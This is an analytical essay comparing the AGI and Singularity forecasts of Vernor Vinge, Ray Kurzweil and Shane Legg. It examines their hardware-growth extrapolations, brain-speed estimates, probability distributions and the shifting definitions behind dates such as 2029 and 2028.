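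In a symposium panel discussion that NASA transcribed, the moderator Geoffrey Landis asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that "design" might be too strong a word. He said builders of the largest computer systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions, keeping what worked, and doing more of it. They would not fully understand the result, he added, just as parents don't fully understand their children.

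Moravec agreed with him. He told the panel that the best robot vision and control programs were now the ones that adjusted thousands of their own settings, because computers had become about a hundred times faster than in the 1970s. So besides using the same price curve, both men expected faster hardware to let machines find programs that nobody could write by hand. If that is wrong, both forecasts are weaker. The transcript doesn't show whether either man got the idea from the other.

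### How he thought it might fail

Vinge tried to imagine what people would see if the Singularity were not going to happen. He mentioned the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against thinking machines. He then described a scenario in which hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing the next generation of machines. Some hardware would be powerful enough to make digital signals seem analog, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

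Vinge did not treat the ten-billion-fold gap as a mere delay. He thought the regular doubling of hardware power depended on design tools becoming smarter, so if neurons were that powerful, progress might level off long before computers caught up. Moravec's extrapolation does not include this feedback. Vinge cited Moravec for the trend but was more careful about what sustained it.

The price trend held up reasonably well until at least 2014, so the levelling-off did not come when Vinge said to look for it. That removes one reason to doubt his forecast, but steady hardware improvement is only a precondition for the event he predicted.

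In his 2003 comments, Vinge decided that he had left out the strongest counter-argument. Even with enough raw hardware, engineers might be unable to organise it to behave in a superhuman way. He proposed a "semi-whimsical" rule, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

maximum software effectiveness ∝ log(hardware effectiveness)

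If software improves with the logarithm of hardware speed, each doubling of speed adds the same small improvement. At one doubling every 18 months, thirty years would make hardware about a million times faster but improve software by only twenty equal steps. Steady hardware growth would then be little help in predicting when machines will think. Vinge proposed watching two trends for evidence either way: how well people managed large software projects, and how far they got in applying biological methods to large parallel and networked systems.

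### What he said afterwards

Vinge did not always put a year on the idea. In an interview with the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, which Elon University quotes, he called his vision "very narrow" and said that if people ever succeed in making machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to smarter ones. He traced this claim to the 1982 panel, and it doesn't depend on Moravec's curve or on any date.

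In 2003, two years before it began, Vinge wrote that he still thought his 2005 to 2030 range was reasonable.

His advice about forecasting had become more cautious by 2005. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told an audience of computing professionals not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", or a single grand projection. He advised them to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. His own 1993 forecast was a poor guide by that standard, because it relied largely on one trend.

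Vinge offered four scenarios. In one, a catastrophe destroys the semiconductors that everything now depends on. In another, hardware stops improving and programmers spend their lives maintaining old code. The third was the Singularity, and the fourth was a world in which the authorities use computers for "ubiquitous law enforcement". He thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome and expected it in the near future, but gave no year. His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

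### 2030 as the end of a range

Vinge never named a most likely year, and 2030 was only the latest date that would not have surprised him. The middle of his range is 2017 or 2018.

Vinge's 2030 is an outer limit and Legg's 2028 is an average, so it is fairer to compare their ranges. Legg's 90% range, 2018 to 2036, starts thirteen years later than Vinge's and ends six years later. Vinge also didn't say how unlikely an outcome had to be to surprise him. If he meant a 10% chance at each end, the 10% after 2030 would include the possibility that the event never happens.

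## Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil also began with a wide range. At the end of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), most of which he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge from about 2001, he said he had basically not changed his view of that period, although he had already published the more exact date of 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

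The two statements are compatible, since 2029 lies inside the window, but a single year needs much more support than a thirty-year range. Kurzweil based his date on a hardware calculation like Moravec's and an argument that the software would follow within a few years.

### Counting the connections

In his 2001 essay on the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by counting its parts:

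- 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron = 100 trillion connections
- 100 trillion connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 cps

This method differs from the one in Moravec's 1998 paper, which scaled up from the retina. Kurzweil didn't have to know what any part of the brain is for. He assumed that most of the computing happens in the connections and that each connection does a fixed number of calculations a second. Sandberg had used nearly the same multiplication to argue against Moravec in 1998 and got 10^16.

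Kurzweil called his inputs conservatively high, and that seems right for the figure of 200 per second. Few neurons fire that fast for long, so his total counts every connection as if it were working at full capacity. The total could still be too low if reproducing one signal takes more than one calculation, and by 2005 he had a second estimate for that case. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he used 10^16 cps for a program that reproduces what each brain region does. He estimated that a program that also captured the important quirks of every neuron and connection would need about a thousand calculations per signal, or 10^19 cps in total.

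Kurzweil based his dates on the lower figure. That is reasonable only if researchers learn enough about each brain region to write an equivalent program, so even his hardware estimate depends on progress in neuroscience.

### A growth rate that grows

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that, in both biology and technology, each stage of progress supplies the tools for the next, so the next one comes sooner. He thought the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. That estimate is a little too short, because it treats each decade as if it ran throughout at the rate reached at its end. With smooth doubling, 25 years would bring about 67 years of progress, and 100 years of progress would take 30.

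For computing, the law implies a curve that bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Kurzweil's 49 machines gave him such a curve, and he fitted this formula to it:

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11.00)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In ordinary exponential growth, the exponent rises by the same amount each year. Here, part of the exponent grows by a factor of 3.4 every century, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

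| Year | What $1,000 buys, by the formula (cps) | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computing power per dollar was already doubling every year, but his own curve doesn't reach that pace until about 2015.

He also tried to derive the shape of the curve from a simple model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the resources that people put into computing. Computing power depends on knowledge, and computers help to produce more knowledge:

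V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

This gives ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. To make the growth speed up, Kurzweil added the assumption that N also grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t), and that it multiplies the rate at which knowledge grows:

dW/dt = c₂NV, which gives W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃ ÷ c₄) e^(c₄t)]

The result is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. (The 2001 essay has an algebra error at this step, which gives an exponent that grows with the square of time. The 2005 appendix has the right form.) All of the acceleration comes from N, so if spending on computing levelled off, the model would return to a fixed doubling time.

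The model doesn't fit Kurzweil's own numbers well. To match his fitted curve, N would have to grow by only 1.2% a year (a factor of 3.4 per century). But according to AI Impacts, he expected yearly spending on computation to rise from more than $100 billion in 2005 to $1 trillion by 2030, or almost 10% a year. At that rate, the curve would bend upwards far more sharply than his data do. The equations therefore show how growth could accelerate, but the dates come from fitting a curve to 49 points and extending it.

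Kurzweil trusted the extension because the trend had survived several changes of technology, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He described each technology as an S-curve that starts slowly, rises steeply and flattens out, and he expected a new one to take over whenever the old one flattened. After flat chips he expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. A trend across several technologies is better evidence than a trend within one, but this one includes only four transitions, and nothing in the model guarantees that a successor will be ready on time. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that he cherry-picked his examples, since plenty of technologies have not followed the law.

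### A brain for $1,000, in 2019, 2020 or 2023

Kurzweil gave several years for hardware parity at $1,000.

| Where he gave it | Brain speed (cps) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 2 × 10^16 | 2019 |
| 2001 essay, in the main text | 2 × 10^16 | around 2020 |
| 2001 essay, from the formula | 2 × 10^16 | around 2023 |
| 2005 appendix, from the formula | 10^16 | around 2023 |

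Kurzweil's forecast of a machine that passes the Turing test stayed at 2029. In 1999 he expected the hardware ten years before that date, and by 2005 he expected it six years before. Halving the estimate of the brain's speed made no visible difference, because at the growth rate of the 2020s computing power doubles in less than a year.

The 2019 and 2029 dates may look more precise than they were. Kurzweil arranged the forecasts in his 1999 book as chapters set in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, the first three of which fall ten, twenty and thirty years after publication. An expectation of about twenty years for hardware and about thirty for intelligence would naturally come out as 2019 and 2029. He put it in nearly those terms on Edge, predicting about twenty years until $1,000 of computing equals the brain, and thirty years, "possibly much sooner", until scientists have a complete map and working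 models of it.

The hardware year also depends on an assumption about chips. Kurzweil expected neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, to become the main kind of computing. He thought hardware built for them could do each calculation at least 100 times more cheaply than a Pentium processor, particularly if it used analog circuits under digital control. He considered that saving equivalent to about six years of hardware progress.

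Kurzweil didn't show where the saving enters the calculation. According to the essay, the data from 2000 onwards assume it, yet the formula runs smoothly through 2000 and reaches 2 × 10^16 cps around the end of 2023. If the curve already includes the saving, conventional computers would not reach that figure until about 2030. If it doesn't, the saving would bring parity forward to about 2018. Either way, this one guess about future chips shifts the date by about as much as the gap between 2023 and 2029. Graphics chips did later make this kind of arithmetic much cheaper, so the guess was good in that respect.

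Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, also depends on his choice of threshold. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, he assumed that $1,000 would buy about 10^17 cps in the early 2030s. A trillion dollars a year would then buy 10^26 cps, his estimate for all human brains combined (10 billion people at 10^16 each). He decided that this would not yet be a Singularity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps, and a year's spending would buy a billion times as much computing as all human brains perform. AI Impacts could not see why he chose this level as the threshold rather than the earlier one. The dates also differ from those in the same book's appendix, where the formula reaches 10^17 cps in 2026 and 10^26 around 2049.

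### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil allowed the years between the hardware's arrival and 2029 for learning how to program it. In 2001 he described two routes. One was to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, until the systems understood language. He expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all of the world's literature. The other route, which he thought was the "most compelling scenario", was to reverse-engineer the human brain and copy its design.

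Copying the brain would start with scanning it. Researchers could already freeze a brain and image it in thin slices, and Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon was planning to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres. Scanners that work from outside the skull were also improving. Kurzweil thought the most practical way to capture every important detail would be to send billions of "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells, through the brain's capillaries.

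Scientists would then turn the scans into mathematical models of each region. Kurzweil said they already had detailed models of several dozen regions, whose results closely matched those of the real tissue. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected the brain's methods to run on much more powerful hardware, where the resulting intelligence could improve its own design.

The timing is tight even if all of this works. Kurzweil needed the software by 2029, but he expected nanobots to be viable by 2030, and thirty years from the Edge talk is about 2031. For the forecast to hold, either the coarser scanning methods would have to be enough or the "possibly much sooner" would have to come true.

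According to AI Impacts' account of the 2005 book, he argued that they would be enough because the resolution of scanning tools and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and models follow closely behind the data. The last step is weak because doubling the data about the brain doesn't double our understanding of it, whereas doubling the number of transistors roughly doubles computing power. Nobody had a measure of understanding that could show whether it was growing exponentially.

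Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this step in a 2011 essay for *Technology Review*. They argued that progress in understanding a natural system slows as that understanding deepens, because each discovery tends to reveal more detail and demand more specialised knowledge. They called this the "complexity brake". In their view, the price of computing could follow Kurzweil's curve exactly while the software fell decades behind.

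Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen feared. The human genome contains the brain's design, he argued, and compresses to only about 50 million bytes. Such a small set of instructions must produce the brain's trillions of connections with a great deal of repetition, so a scientist who understands the pattern doesn't have to study every copy.

The size of the genome limits how much inherited design there is to find, but it is a weak guide to how long the search will take. Mathematicians have spent centuries on problems that can be stated in one line. The 50 million bytes also leave out the cells that can already read the genome and the years of experience that a brain needs to develop. Allen's essay has a weakness too, because its brake explains why progress might be slow but not how slow. AI Impacts concluded that settling the dispute would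 take better measures of progress in neuroscience and a better idea of how much that progress matters for software.

The software came mostly from the other route. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil traced the recent advances in AI to neural networks with many layers. He recalled that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer network, told him in 1964 that adding layers would fix its failures. By his account, researchers largely ignored the approach until the mid-2010s, when computing became cheap enough to train such networks on sufficient examples. He wrote that one of its main advantages is that it solves problems without anyone having to understand them.

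This supports Kurzweil's general position, because cheap computing did lead to the software, much as Moravec and Vinge had hoped. It supports his 2029 date less than it may seem to, because he had justified the years he allowed between having the hardware and achieving intelligence mainly by the pace of neuroscience, which didn't produce the systems he now points to. Allen and Greaves may have been right about the brain but drawn the wrong conclusion about AI.

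### A straighter curve

The 2024 book has a new chart of price-performance from 1939 to 2023. Kurzweil describes the trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth is exponential, with a fairly steady doubling time. He gives that time as about 16 months. He adds that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, which matches a doubling every 16 months over eighteen years.

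His formula from that book predicted a roughly 220,000-fold increase over the same period, about twenty times the increase he reports. The growth rate didn't keep rising as he had expected. The table below starts from the formula's value for 2005, about 5 × 10^10 cps for $1,000, and compares his old curve with steady doubling every 16 months.

| Brain speed (cps) | Year $1,000 buys it, by the formula | With steady doubling every 16 months |
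|---|---|---|
| 10^16 (2005 estimate) | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2 × 10^16 (1999 and 2001 estimate) | 2024 | 2030 |
| 10^19 (every neuron in detail) | 2032 | 2042 |

By Kurzweil's own later figures, a $1,000 computer matches his 2005 brain estimate in about 2029, which leaves no time for the software. If the forecast rests on the hardware calculation, this is a serious problem, because the date should have moved by about six years, but he kept it at 2029.

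One can defend Kurzweil by dropping the $1,000 requirement, as Grace did in her criticism of Moravec, since AI developers spend far more. He notes that by 2023 a single rented Google Cloud A3 virtual machine could perform about 2.6 × 10^19 operations a second, which is above even his estimate for simulating every neuron. These are probably low-precision operations, so the comparison is rough. On this defence the hardware was ready on time, but the price of a home computer had little to do with when AI would arrive, and it no longer explains why the year should be 2029 rather than 2025 or 2035.

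### The bet and the meaning of the forecast

Kurzweil committed himself further in 2002 with his bet against Kapor. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the bet's rules, the computer has to pass as human for six hours in total, against judges who know that one of their four conversation partners is a machine. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that these rules are much harder than other interpretations of Turing's test.

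The test is hard partly because a program has to hide abilities that people lack. Kurzweil points out that a program which solved any mathematical problem instantly would give itself away, so it has to seem much less capable than it is. By the time it can pass, he expects it to be far beyond the best humans in most fields. The bet is therefore a clear test of his date but a poor test of human-level ability, since Kapor could win at the end of 2029 even if machines had long outperformed people at most work, provided that none of them could imitate a person well enough.

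Kurzweil has also changed how he describes the forecast event over the years. In the 2024 book, he describes his 1999 prediction as one of an AI that can communicate by text indistinguishably from a human. In an interview about the book on Science Friday, he said he had predicted that by 2029 "we'd reach the Turing test and also AGI", and explained AGI as a computer that can do basically anything a human can. In January 2026, on the Moonshots podcast, he took AGI to mean performing at expert level in thousands of fields and combining insights across them, which no single person can do.

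He kept the 2029 date under this harder standard. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying on the podcast, "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." Asked in effect to choose between his own date and Elon Musk's 2026, he said that 2026 would bring many things that remind people of AGI without convincing them, and that 2027 or 2028 was possible. So 2029 is now something like an outer limit for him, as 2030 was for Vinge. In his 1999 and 2005 books, 2029 was closer to the date he expected, with the hardware arriving several years earlier.

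Other people's forecasts have moved towards Kurzweil's. He has said that Stanford organised a conference in 2000 because of his prediction, and that about 80% of the several hundred AI experts there agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. In 2024 he cited a 2018 survey that put it at around 2060, and noted that by May 2022 the consensus on Metaculus matched his date. He had held that date for more than two decades while it was unpopular, which is good evidence that he didn't get it by following most experts.

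### What he took from Vinge and Moravec

Kurzweil took the word "Singularity" and some of the thinking behind it from Vinge. In his 2001 essay, he quotes von Neumann, mentions Good's "intelligence explosion", and credits Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) and 1993 symposium paper. He gave the word his own meaning, and there is no sign that he took a date from Vinge. His 1990 forecast window came out before Vinge's paper, and Vinge never offered a calculation that Kurzweil could have reused.

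Moravec's influence is easier to trace because it concerns numbers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil reviewed Moravec's retina calculation along with others' estimates based on hearing and on the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement. These ranged from 10^14 to 10^15 cps, and he chose 10^16 to be safe. Leaving out Moravec's figure would hardly have changed the result. Kurzweil's earlier figure of 2 × 10^16 cps, from 1999 and 2001, came from his own count of connections.

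The price data matter more. LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates* reproduces remarks in which Kurzweil says he used the price-performance data in 1999 to predict human-level computers by 2029. Some of his figures for old computers came from Moravec. Kurzweil inferred that growth was accelerating by comparing the slow doublings of the early twentieth century with the fast ones at its end, so an error in the price or speed of a machine from 1920 would change the curvature of his trend, which put parity in 2023 instead of about 2029. The same error would barely affect a forecast that simply extended the trend of the 1990s.

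## Legg's 2028

Legg has been more open than the other three about where his forecast came from. In an October 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how he had arrived at such a plausible date when hardly anyone was talking about AI. Legg traced his beliefs to "around 2001 after reading Ray Kurzweil's The Age of Spiritual Machines". He came to accept the book's claims that computing would grow exponentially for at least a few decades and that the world's data would too.

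Legg built the rest of the argument himself. If computing and data keep growing, an algorithm that improves with more of both becomes increasingly valuable, so researchers have a strong incentive to look for one. He thought they would very likely succeed. A better algorithm would then make the existing computers and data more valuable, which would attract more investment in algorithms, computing and data. From the trends, he also concluded that during the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected "big things" to start happening around then, and AGI to follow eventually.

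Legg's argument resembles Kurzweil's calculation, since both extend an exponential curve until it crosses a human benchmark. But Legg's benchmark was a lifetime of experience, whereas Kurzweil's was the brain's speed. Legg's argument is also vaguer about the last step, because it doesn't explain why AGI should come three years after models pass the benchmark and not thirty. By 2023 he thought models were just passing his benchmark.

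Legg gave this account 22 years after the event, and it doesn't quite match what he wrote closer to the time. His December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, covers supercomputers, the brain and new learning algorithms, but not the growth of data. He may have had the data argument in mind all along, or he may have given it more weight after language models trained on Internet text showed how much data matters. The credit to Kurzweil is better supported, because Legg told TIME the same thing.

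Legg borrowed Kurzweil's assumption of steady exponential growth but not his year. Kurzweil's 1999 book put cheap brain-speed hardware in 2019 and the Turing test in 2029, while Legg wrote in 2009 that his own prediction "for the last 10 years" had been 2025. (The ten years must be a round number, because he made the prediction after reading the book.) A mistake in the growth assumption would have misled both men, even though they chose different years.

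### A mean that became a median

Legg's 2028 date was originally the mean of a probability distribution, which he adopted in 2009 in place of his single date of 2025. He kept 2025 as the mode. At the end of 2011 he left both numbers unchanged and specified that the distribution was log-normal, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". Patel later read this statement back to him.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. The waiting time itself can't be negative, and the late dates form a long tail. Two parameters fix the curve, μ for its middle and σ for its spread:

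mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode leaves e^(3σ²/2), so Legg's two numbers are enough to find the median. Counted from 2009, his mode is 16 years away and his mean 19:

- σ² = ⅔ × ln(19 ÷ 16) = 0.115
- median = 16 × e^0.115 = 17.9 years

The median is therefore about 2027, and the chance of AGI by 2028 is about 57%. The narrowest interval containing 90% of the probability runs from 2018 to 2038, close to the 2018 to 2036 that Legg gave in 2009. He therefore probably had a similar distribution in mind two years before he named it.

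In the 2023 interview, Patel quoted the "mean of 2028" and Legg ended his answer with "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028". Journalists then backdated this wording. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) reported that Legg had first announced the 50-50 chance on his blog in 2011. Fortune (2025) reported that he had "for decades" called 2028 his "median forecast". The blog posts give a mode and a mean but no median, and his date was 2025 until 2009.

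Still, the journalists got his opinion roughly right. Answering emailed questions about risks from AI in 2011, Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. Under the log-normal curve he described that December, the chance of AGI coming after 2050 is below 1%, but his emailed answer allowed 10%. He seems to have been much surer of the middle of his forecast than of its late end.

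Legg has also given a less exact median. *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022) quotes him saying on DeepMind's podcast in February 2022 that he had always felt the chance was about 50-50 "somewhere around 2030-ish". He added that AGI might come within a decade and, if not, in "say three decades or so". His forecast is so wide that moving the median between 2027 and 2030 makes little difference.

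The passage of time matters more, because each year without AGI removes the early part of the 2009 curve and lowers the chance of AGI by 2028.

| AGI has not arrived by the end of | Chance of AGI by 2028, on the 2009 curve |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 57% |
| 2023 | 44% |
| 2025 | 32% |

Legg nevertheless put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% in October 2023 and again in December 2025. To give the same estimate with less time left, he must have become more optimistic about the remaining years, presumably because of what AI systems had learned to do. His forecast has therefore changed more since 2009 than the constant year suggests, and the recent versions rest partly on evidence that neither he nor Kurzweil had when they started.

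### Supercomputers instead of home computers

Moravec and Kurzweil tracked how much computing power $1,000 buys, while Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over the previous fifty years. He used their scores on LINPACK, a benchmark that times a machine as it solves large systems of linear equations. He compiled the data himself and tried to correct for changes in how speed was measured. The first points after 2010 represented machines that were already partly built. The point for 2019 represented a machine that IBM was still discussing how to build, and he marked it in grey because nine years was a long way ahead.

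Legg predicted that the fastest machine would reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed a little. That hundredfold increase in ten years requires speed to double every 18 months. The American supercomputer Frontier was the first to pass 10^18 on this benchmark, in 2022, about two years later than he predicted.

Legg was confident the growth would continue because people had told him in 1990, and others in 2000, that it couldn't last another decade, and both groups were wrong. Moravec had made the same argument about the engineers of the 1970s, and it has the same weakness here.

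Because Legg used supercomputers, he didn't have to decide how cheap a machine must be before anyone would use it to imitate a person, a judgement that added some twenty years to Moravec's date. He also doubted Kurzweil's double exponential. Kurzweil's later figures show a fairly steady doubling time, so Legg avoided a mistake he could easily have shared with Kurzweil.

The graph can't be used to date AGI, however, because Legg never said how many FLOPS AGI needs. He thought computing was already close to sufficient. A commenter on his post objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so computer hardware must be on the wrong path. Legg answered that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed, so a chip with 100 times as many cores, each running at a tenth of the speed, does ten times as much work for the same energy. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second,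 while processors run at billions of cycles a second, and graphics chips were becoming more like the brain by using many slower cores.

Those chips turned out to matter more than the supercomputers. Legg had read that graphics cards weaker than the best of 2009 trained deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

### Reinforcement learning and the cortex

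Legg's view of the brain is the part of his forecast least influenced by the other three. In 2009 he was working at University College London under the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, and he wrote that he had encountered far more neuroscience that year than ever before.

Legg was impressed by the brain's system for reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards which actions to take. It appeared to use a version of temporal difference learning, a method that researchers already used in machines. The learner predicts future reward, predicts it again a moment later, and uses the difference to adjust the earlier prediction. Experiments had not yet shown which of three known variants the brain uses, but they suggested that it switches between planning with a model of the world and acting out of habit.

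Legg treated such findings as hints for designers. People had told him for years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but the brain's use of it suggested otherwise. He argued that with each hint the space that must contain a working design "contracts exponentially". This is a reasonable way to think about search, but he had no measure of how large the space was or how much each hint removed. Kurzweil's claim that brain science was advancing exponentially has the same weakness.

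Legg called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack". He expected researchers to have better wiring diagrams soon but doubted that these alone would explain much. He thought neuroscientists who studied the cortex would be of little use to AGI designers for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would instead produce models powerful enough to do the cortex's job within about ten years. His forecast therefore did not require scientists to understand the whole brain, which was the step in Kurzweil's argument that Allen and Greaves attacked.

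His doctoral work on a mathematical theory of intelligence gave him another reason to expect this. The theory starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of predicting the next item in a sequence. The method uses every program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. Legg's collaborator Marcus Hutter showed how to turn such a predictor into a general agent, called AIXI, by adding search and a reward signal. Legg told Patel that a good enough sequence predictor therefore solves much of the problem of AGI, and that large language models are "incredibly good sequence predictors".

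That fits his 2009 guess fairly well, though language models became convincing some years after his ten-year mark and differ from the networks he listed. The theory also explains, without Moravec's curve, why he thought AGI was achievable. It doesn't contain a date, so he still needed the growth of computing to set one.

### The Halloween scenario

Legg had combined the hardware and the neuroscience two months before the post, in a talk at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. The futurist David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, described the last of its 43 slides. It listed three things that Legg assumed would be true by the early 2020s:

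1. Desktop computers that perform 10^15 FLOPS are widely available.
2. AI researchers have powerful algorithms that explain and reproduce what deep belief networks do.
3. Scientists understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.

In that case, Legg argued, many research groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than their own machines. An algorithm that was almost at human level on a desktop might then suddenly become superintelligent. Legg called this the Halloween scenario because he expected nobody would have a practical theory for making such a system safe by then.

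In Legg's scenario, cheap computers let many people experiment, which was Moravec's point about the computer on the researcher's desk, and supercomputers supply the final jump. This also answers Hanson's question about why one shouldn't simply buy a few researchers a supercomputer, because in Legg's account somebody must first find an algorithm worth running on it.

Wood considered the hardware assumption a modest extrapolation. A good PC in 2009 ran at about 10^13 FLOPS, so desktops needed a hundredfold improvement in a little over a decade. For reinforcement learning, Legg relied on researchers in the field. He had asked several of them whether they would understand the brain's system before 2020, and they typically answered that they should understand it "well before then". They were forecasting the success of their own field, so their answers were unlikely to be cautious. To support the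 idea of a general learning algorithm, he described an approximation of AIXI that had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man without knowing the rules in advance.

One of Wood's readers objected that getting close to human level might take 10,000 of the fastest machines Legg imagined. Legg had no figure for how much computing AGI requires, so nothing in the talk rules this out. At one doubling every 18 months, making up a 10,000-fold shortfall would take another twenty years.

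At the end of 2011, Legg also expected to see an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple new problems. The closest match is probably DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm. It appeared in 2022, two or three years late, and did not process sound. The forecast was still good by the standards of AI forecasts, although Legg's own company built Gato.

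### Who agreed with him

In a comment on the 2009 post, Shulman objected that equally informed people would not give such similar dates. He was criticizing the width of Legg's range, and argued that 90% confidence that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036 requires "a good explanation of why others are coming to different conclusions".

Legg conceded a likely selection bias in "who I ask and who bothers to study all these areas". The second source of bias is harder to fix. Legg could have asked more people, but in 2009 anyone who combined theoretical neuroscience with an interest in AGI and exponential computing had probably started out suspecting that AGI was coming.

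Legg said of Tenenbaum's disagreement, "Let's hope that he's right," then set it aside because it came from cognitive science. Shulman asked him why, and whether he had much exposure to the field. Legg admitted that he did not, mentioned a few papers that people had sent him some years earlier, and said that the work usually seemed "shaky and speculative" to him, more like philosophy than science. Dismissing a field on that basis does not adequately explain why its experts disagree, and Legg did not change his 90% range.

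Other comments were mixed. One reader had gone through a fair share of neuroscience papers that year and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI, so even people with similar reading did not all draw Legg's conclusion. Another, Tim Tyler, linked to his own estimate from October 2008 and noted that the two seemed to agree "to the year". But Tyler read Legg's blog and shared his interests, so the match adds very little support to the forecast unless Tyler had worked from different evidence.

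Legg couldn't easily have found a better sample. He wrote that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no online presence and avoided the subject in their papers, because they feared that colleagues would think they were cranks.

### What has to happen by 2028

Legg's 2009 forecast was for "roughly human level AGI", which he did not define. He predicted that when it arrived, sceptics would deny that it had happened.

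| Date of statement | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | mode 2025, mean 2028 |
| February 2022 | AGI | even odds around 2030 |
| October 2023 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | "Minimal AGI", with the same meaning | 50% by 2028 |
| September 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |

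In the 2023 interview, Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can manage. He told Patel that no single test, such as finishing Minecraft or getting a perfect score on a benchmark, would be enough to show this. The machine would have to match people across a broad suite of tests, and critics would then have to search deliberately for an ordinary mental task it could not do and fail to find one. "By 2028" seems to include 2028 itself, because he joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong.

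Legg's forecast does not require AGI to affect the economy. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that at the SXSW festival Legg stood by his even odds, but thought that putting AGI to practical use was "decades away" because costs must fall and robotics must mature. Moravec's date required a machine that cost about $1,000, whereas Legg's forecast can come true with a system that is too expensive for most employers.

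By December 2025 he was calling this event "minimal AGI". In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he told the mathematician Hannah Fry that it was probably about two years away, though it might take one year or five. He kept the test suite and proposed giving a team a month or two, with full access to the system, to find a typical human ability it lacked, and a single failure would disqualify the system.

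The AI systems of 2025 spoke some 150 languages, but they were poor at learning a new skill over weeks, as a person does in a new job. They also had trouble judging which of two cars in a picture was really bigger when one was further away. Legg saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these faults, but thought some would take new algorithms as well as more data.

Legg reserved the term "full AGI" for a machine that can do everything human minds can, including inventing new physical theories or composing great symphonies. The Decoder reports that he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. If "human-level AI" means a match for the best human scientists, his forecast is therefore for the early 2030s.

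He told Fry that people who gave him very different dates often defined AGI differently, and that he sometimes agreed with them about what would happen. Two people may also name the same year but expect different things to happen.

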